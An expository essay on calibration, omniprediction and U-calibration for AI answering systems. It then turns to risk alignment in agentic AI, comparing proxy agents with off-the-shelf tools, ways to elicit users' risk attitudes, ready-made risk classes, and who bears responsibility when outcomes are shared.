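A predictor trained for one person's attitude to uncertainty can't always be adjusted to suit another's. Suppose an answer has an amount x₁ of evidence for it and x₂ against it, and is right with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), a formula from the same paper. Ana wants answers when x₁ is greater than x₂, so a system trained for her might learn only the difference between them. Ben wants answers when x₁ is more than three times x₂, which means a probability above 75%. He would want an answer with 0.4 for and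 0.1 against, which has a probability of 80%, but not one with 0.9 for and 0.4 against, which has a probability of 69%. The difference is 0.3 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second, so any cut-off on the difference that let the first through would also let the second through.

An omnipredictor is a single set of probabilities that avoids this problem. For every penalty scheme in a given family, a user who treats the probabilities as true does nearly as well as with the best rule for that scheme from a given collection. Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibrated probabilities have this property for a broad family of schemes, including those with a fixed penalty for each kind of mistake. Multicalibrated probabilities match the frequencies both overall and within many overlapping groups of cases, such as questions about children and questions about drug interactions. The guarantee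 is relative, so if every rule in the collection is poor, the omnipredictor may be poor too.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who knows nothing about the user's losses, and shows that a good average score can hide serious harm to some users. To adapt its example, suppose half of a system's answers are right. The system always reports a confidence of either 100% or 0%, and these reports are correct 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 of a system that always reports 50%. Ana, who loses 1 point for an error, gains 0.3 points per question by following the first system. Chloe, who loses 9 points for an error, loses 0.5 points per question. With the second system, she would decline every answer and lose nothing.

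U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user could have, provided their utilities stay within fixed limits. Regret here means how much better the user would have done by knowing only the overall share of right answers. U-calibration error is never more than four times the ordinary calibration error, so well-calibrated probabilities are safe for everyone. But a system can be safe without being strictly calibrated. If it moves every forecast of 50% by a different tiny amount towards what happens, each number appears only once and the strict calibration error becomes huge, but no user is worse off.

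This makes U-calibration easier to achieve. Even in the worst case, a forecaster can keep U-calibration error roughly proportional to the square root of the number of questions, which is impossible for ordinary calibration error. U-calibration is also fairly easy to test. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the largest regret of any user is at most twice the largest regret among users with a single threshold. So a developer who checks the system at every threshold from 0 to 1 also gets an upper limit on the regret of users with more complicated choices.

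U-calibration protects users from being misled but doesn't require the system to be informative. A system that reports the overall share of right answers every time has no U-calibration error. Omniprediction can require more, because it compares the system with rules that can use the details of each question.

### How far one set of probabilities can go

Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) report in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* that, for many ways of penalizing errors, serving everyone takes hardly more data than serving one person. Among the answers with probabilities above any threshold, the number that are right has to match the number the probabilities imply, and the competing rules must not be able to predict the system's remaining errors. The probabilities don't have to match the frequency of right answers at every probability level.

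However, *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee this for every possible threshold when questions arrive one at a time. Even with two simple competing rules, an opponent can choose questions so that, at some threshold identified afterwards, one of the rules makes no mistakes while the system makes many. The regret can be at least a twelfth of the number of questions. The 2025 paper had claimed low regret for a class of loss functions that includes this case, but the claim needs a further restriction, such as limiting the competing rules to a fixed list of values.

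For an AI developer, the simplest solution is to let users choose from a fixed list of thresholds, because the problem arises only when a threshold can take any value. The guarantee weakens slowly as the list grows. With 1,000 competing rules, going from one threshold to 100 raises the limit on regret by about 29%, ignoring constants. The impossibility result also describes a worst case in which questions are chosen to defeat the system, which ordinary users don't do. When the questions come from a stable source, the 2025 paper has a separate method that covers every threshold.

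The Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm, a simple correction from 1955, also helps. It sorts answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group is right less often. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that the result is an omnipredictor compared with every adjustment that keeps the original order of confidence. A developer can therefore correct a model's confidence once for users with many different thresholds, although the correction doesn't help if the model puts its answers in the wrong order.

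A small calibration error can still allow a larger loss. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) bounds the omniprediction error by a multiple of the square root of the smooth calibration error, a measure that changes little when forecasts move slightly. A developer would have to cut the calibration error to a quarter to halve this bound. The bound also applies only to comparisons with other calibrated forecasts. Competing with every possible rule is much harder. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that doing so amounts to estimating the true probability for each case, which can take a great deal of data.

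A number that leads to good decisions isn't necessarily a true probability. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor doesn't need to be right on average. A simple case is a system that reports 100% whenever the true figure is 95%. Ana, Ben and Chloe would all make the right choice, but the report would mislead a user with a threshold of 97%, and anyone who only wanted to know the odds. Developers who promise users a probability should also test its calibration.

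### What a number leaves to the user

These guarantees depend on users reading the number correctly and then applying their own thresholds. If Ben reads every probability as 10 percentage points lower than it is, he behaves as if his threshold were 0.85 and loses 0.005 per question. If the three users' root-mean-square misreading were about 16.5 points, they would lose as much with reported probabilities as they did with the single setting.

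Reporting a number beside an answer also differs from abstaining, because Chloe may find it hard to ignore an answer once she has read it, as people did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Software could avoid both problems by storing Chloe's threshold and hiding any answer whose number falls below it, but she would first have to choose a threshold.

Somebody has to decide how much risk an AI system takes when it acts. An assistant booking a flight can't just report a probability, because it has to either buy the ticket or not. It could ask the user to approve every step, but then it would save them little work.

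### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contains the fullest discussion of this choice. It is a set of three papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, funded by an OpenAI grant. The papers cover AI agents that carry out complex actions with little supervision, and focus on how much people want to avoid the worst outcomes, not on ambiguity.

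In one example, Nate and Kate both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the better one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the worse restaurant because it is certain to have a table. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose correctly for both of them.

A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets or limits its attitude to risk, though users may be able to choose between several tools. A proxy suits tasks where the assistant represents someone, such as sending emails in their name, and people who care about how much risk is taken for them as well as the result. An off-the-shelf tool suits people who mainly want good results, and who may get them from an assistant that is bolder or more careful than they are.

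Clatterbuck and colleagues describe seven arrangements, from the least developer control to the most.

| Arrangement | What determines the system's attitude |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | The user's attitude, whatever it is |
| Deference with limits | The user's attitude, unless it is unreasonable |
| Adjustable default | The developer's choice, moved partly towards the user's attitude |
| Demographic setting | The usual attitude in the user's group |
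| Menu | The user's choice among the developer's options |
| Setting by context | The developer's choice for each subject or level of stakes |
| Single fixed setting | The developer's choice, the same everywhere |

Demographic settings look like a weak option because they would recover so little of the loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent could start out more cautious with women, but they cite a sceptical review of the evidence and note that such stereotyping may be unfair. A menu of settings recovers much more of the loss if users can find the right one.

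### Finding out what a user wants

A proxy agent needs detailed information about its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues match three kinds of data with three ways of training a model. The model can imitate what the user has done, follow the user's description of their own attitude, or learn from the user's choices between gambles. The researchers trust the choices between gambles least. Different ways of asking about gambles can give opposite answers about which of two people is more cautious, and in one experiment they cite, people avoided risk more with real money than in imaginary choices.

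Past behaviour is more realistic but harder to interpret. A trading app records which shares someone bought, but not which others they considered or why they rejected them. People's memories of particular decisions are also unreliable. Even an accurate record doesn't show which attitude to copy. Someone who always chooses the safest investment may end up with too little to retire on, a risk they also want to avoid.

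Clatterbuck and colleagues are more optimistic about asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In German research with about 22,000 people, the answers predicted risk-taking in experiments with real payoffs. A single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's reported willingness to take risks across areas such as health, driving and money.

Their criticism of choices between gambles applies less to the Dutch panel, which used real payments and repeated questions, but cost is a bigger obstacle there.

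### Ready-made risk classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using the 0-to-10 question to place each user in one of five classes, from extreme risk aversion to extreme love of risk. A travel assistant would have someone who answers 0 or 1 arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant could then learn from the user's feedback about travel without applying what it learns to their health or investments.

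Judging by the loss formula, five classes seem to be enough. If thresholds are spread evenly over a range and the developer divides it into k equal classes, each with its own setting, the average loss falls to 1/k² of the loss from a single setting. Three classes would remove 89% of the loss and five would remove 96%, so fitting each user exactly could remove at most another 4%. Putting people in the right class matters more, because if everyone were put in a class next to their own, the loss with five classes would be 52% of the loss from a single setting.

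The 0-to-10 question might cause errors of that kind. The developer has to judge how to translate an answer of 5 into three hours at an airport or a threshold of 0.75, and people may use the scale differently. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't test the scheme, and they call for more research on it, including whether some users would be happier with a class that doesn't match their own attitude.

Later experiments suggest that either approach could be difficult to implement. Liu, Yang and Tam got weak results from training models on personas' attitudes, which is discouraging for proxy agents. Ready-made classes could also fail if developers created them with prompts alone, because Tak and colleagues found that prompts change a model's attitude imprecisely. A developer would have to measure how each class behaves instead of trusting its label.

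The measurements would also help users choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues liken the menu to pension plans, where savers can compare the past returns and losses of a few portfolios. In the example they reproduce, the conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, while the aggressive one returned 10%, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A travel assistant could similarly report how many flights each version's users missed and how long they waited at airports.

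An answering system could do the same. If its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, at a setting of 0.50 it would answer half of all questions and get 25% of those answers wrong. At 0.825, it would answer 17.5% of questions and get about 9% of those answers wrong. Users might find these figures easier to compare than thresholds.

### Responsibility and limits

Giving users a choice also gives them some responsibility for the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an AI agent usually acts jointly with its user and developer, so its independence doesn't excuse them. How much responsibility each person has depends on what they understood and could control.

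Their main cautionary example is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although Uber had turned off an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. The car alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. An AI agent that asks for approval at the last moment, or offers a risk setting without explaining its effects, would likewise give users responsibility without real control.

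Developers may also have to refuse some settings. A self-driving car shouldn't go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit just because its owner likes speed, and a financial assistant that put all its client's savings into lottery tickets might be reckless even if the client asked for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't give a general limit, because what is reasonable depends on the stakes and the subject.

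They are less sure than Buchak that the default should be cautious for people whose attitudes are unknown. A client whose adviser avoids every risk may miss the chance of a much better pension, and has reason to complain about that too. Assuming that a missed gain matters less than an equal loss is already cautious, so the developer's own attitude to risk can influence the default. The developer also has its own reason to prefer caution, because a spectacular error may damage its reputation more than many missed opportunities would.

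Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf tools have considerable advantages over proxies. They are easier to build with the information developers can realistically collect, and easier to test and limit. The case against individual settings is weaker for an assistant that only answers questions. Software can compare the same calibrated probability with any threshold, so a developer doesn't have to build and test a separate model for each user.

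### When one setting is unavoidable

A useful test is whether changing one user's setting would affect anyone else. If Ana gets an answer about her own medicine at 70% confidence, Chloe can still get "I don't know" about hers. A single setting for their private questions is a convenience, and separate settings would avoid the loss it causes.

A single setting can still be reasonable for convenience when it causes little loss or few people would use the alternatives. Suppose four-fifths of users never open the settings, and their thresholds vary as much as everyone else's. Even if the options perfectly suited everyone who chose one, they would remove only a fifth of the total loss, and the developer would still have to choose a default for the other users.

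People can't have individual settings when they share one outcome. A joke on a public page either stays up or comes down for all its readers. An AI system that distributes electricity can't take a risk with the grid for some homes on a power line and avoid it for their neighbours. The developer can use different settings for different situations, but in each one, somebody has to combine the attitudes of everyone affected.

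When third parties could be harmed, a personal setting may still be possible, but the user may lack the authority to choose it alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late. A self-driving car that copied this caution about lateness might speed to be sure of arriving on time, endangering pedestrians. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a nurse asks an AI system about a patient's medicine, since the patient would suffer from a wrong answer.

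Some decisions belong partly to each category. A benefits agency could let each claimant choose between a fast decision by an AI program and a slower one by a public servant, because a wrongly rejected claim mainly hurts the claimant. Dong and colleagues found wide differences in how people make that trade-off, so the choice could be valuable. But claimants can't also set the program's confidence threshold for approving their claims, because taxpayers bear the cost of wrongly approved ones.
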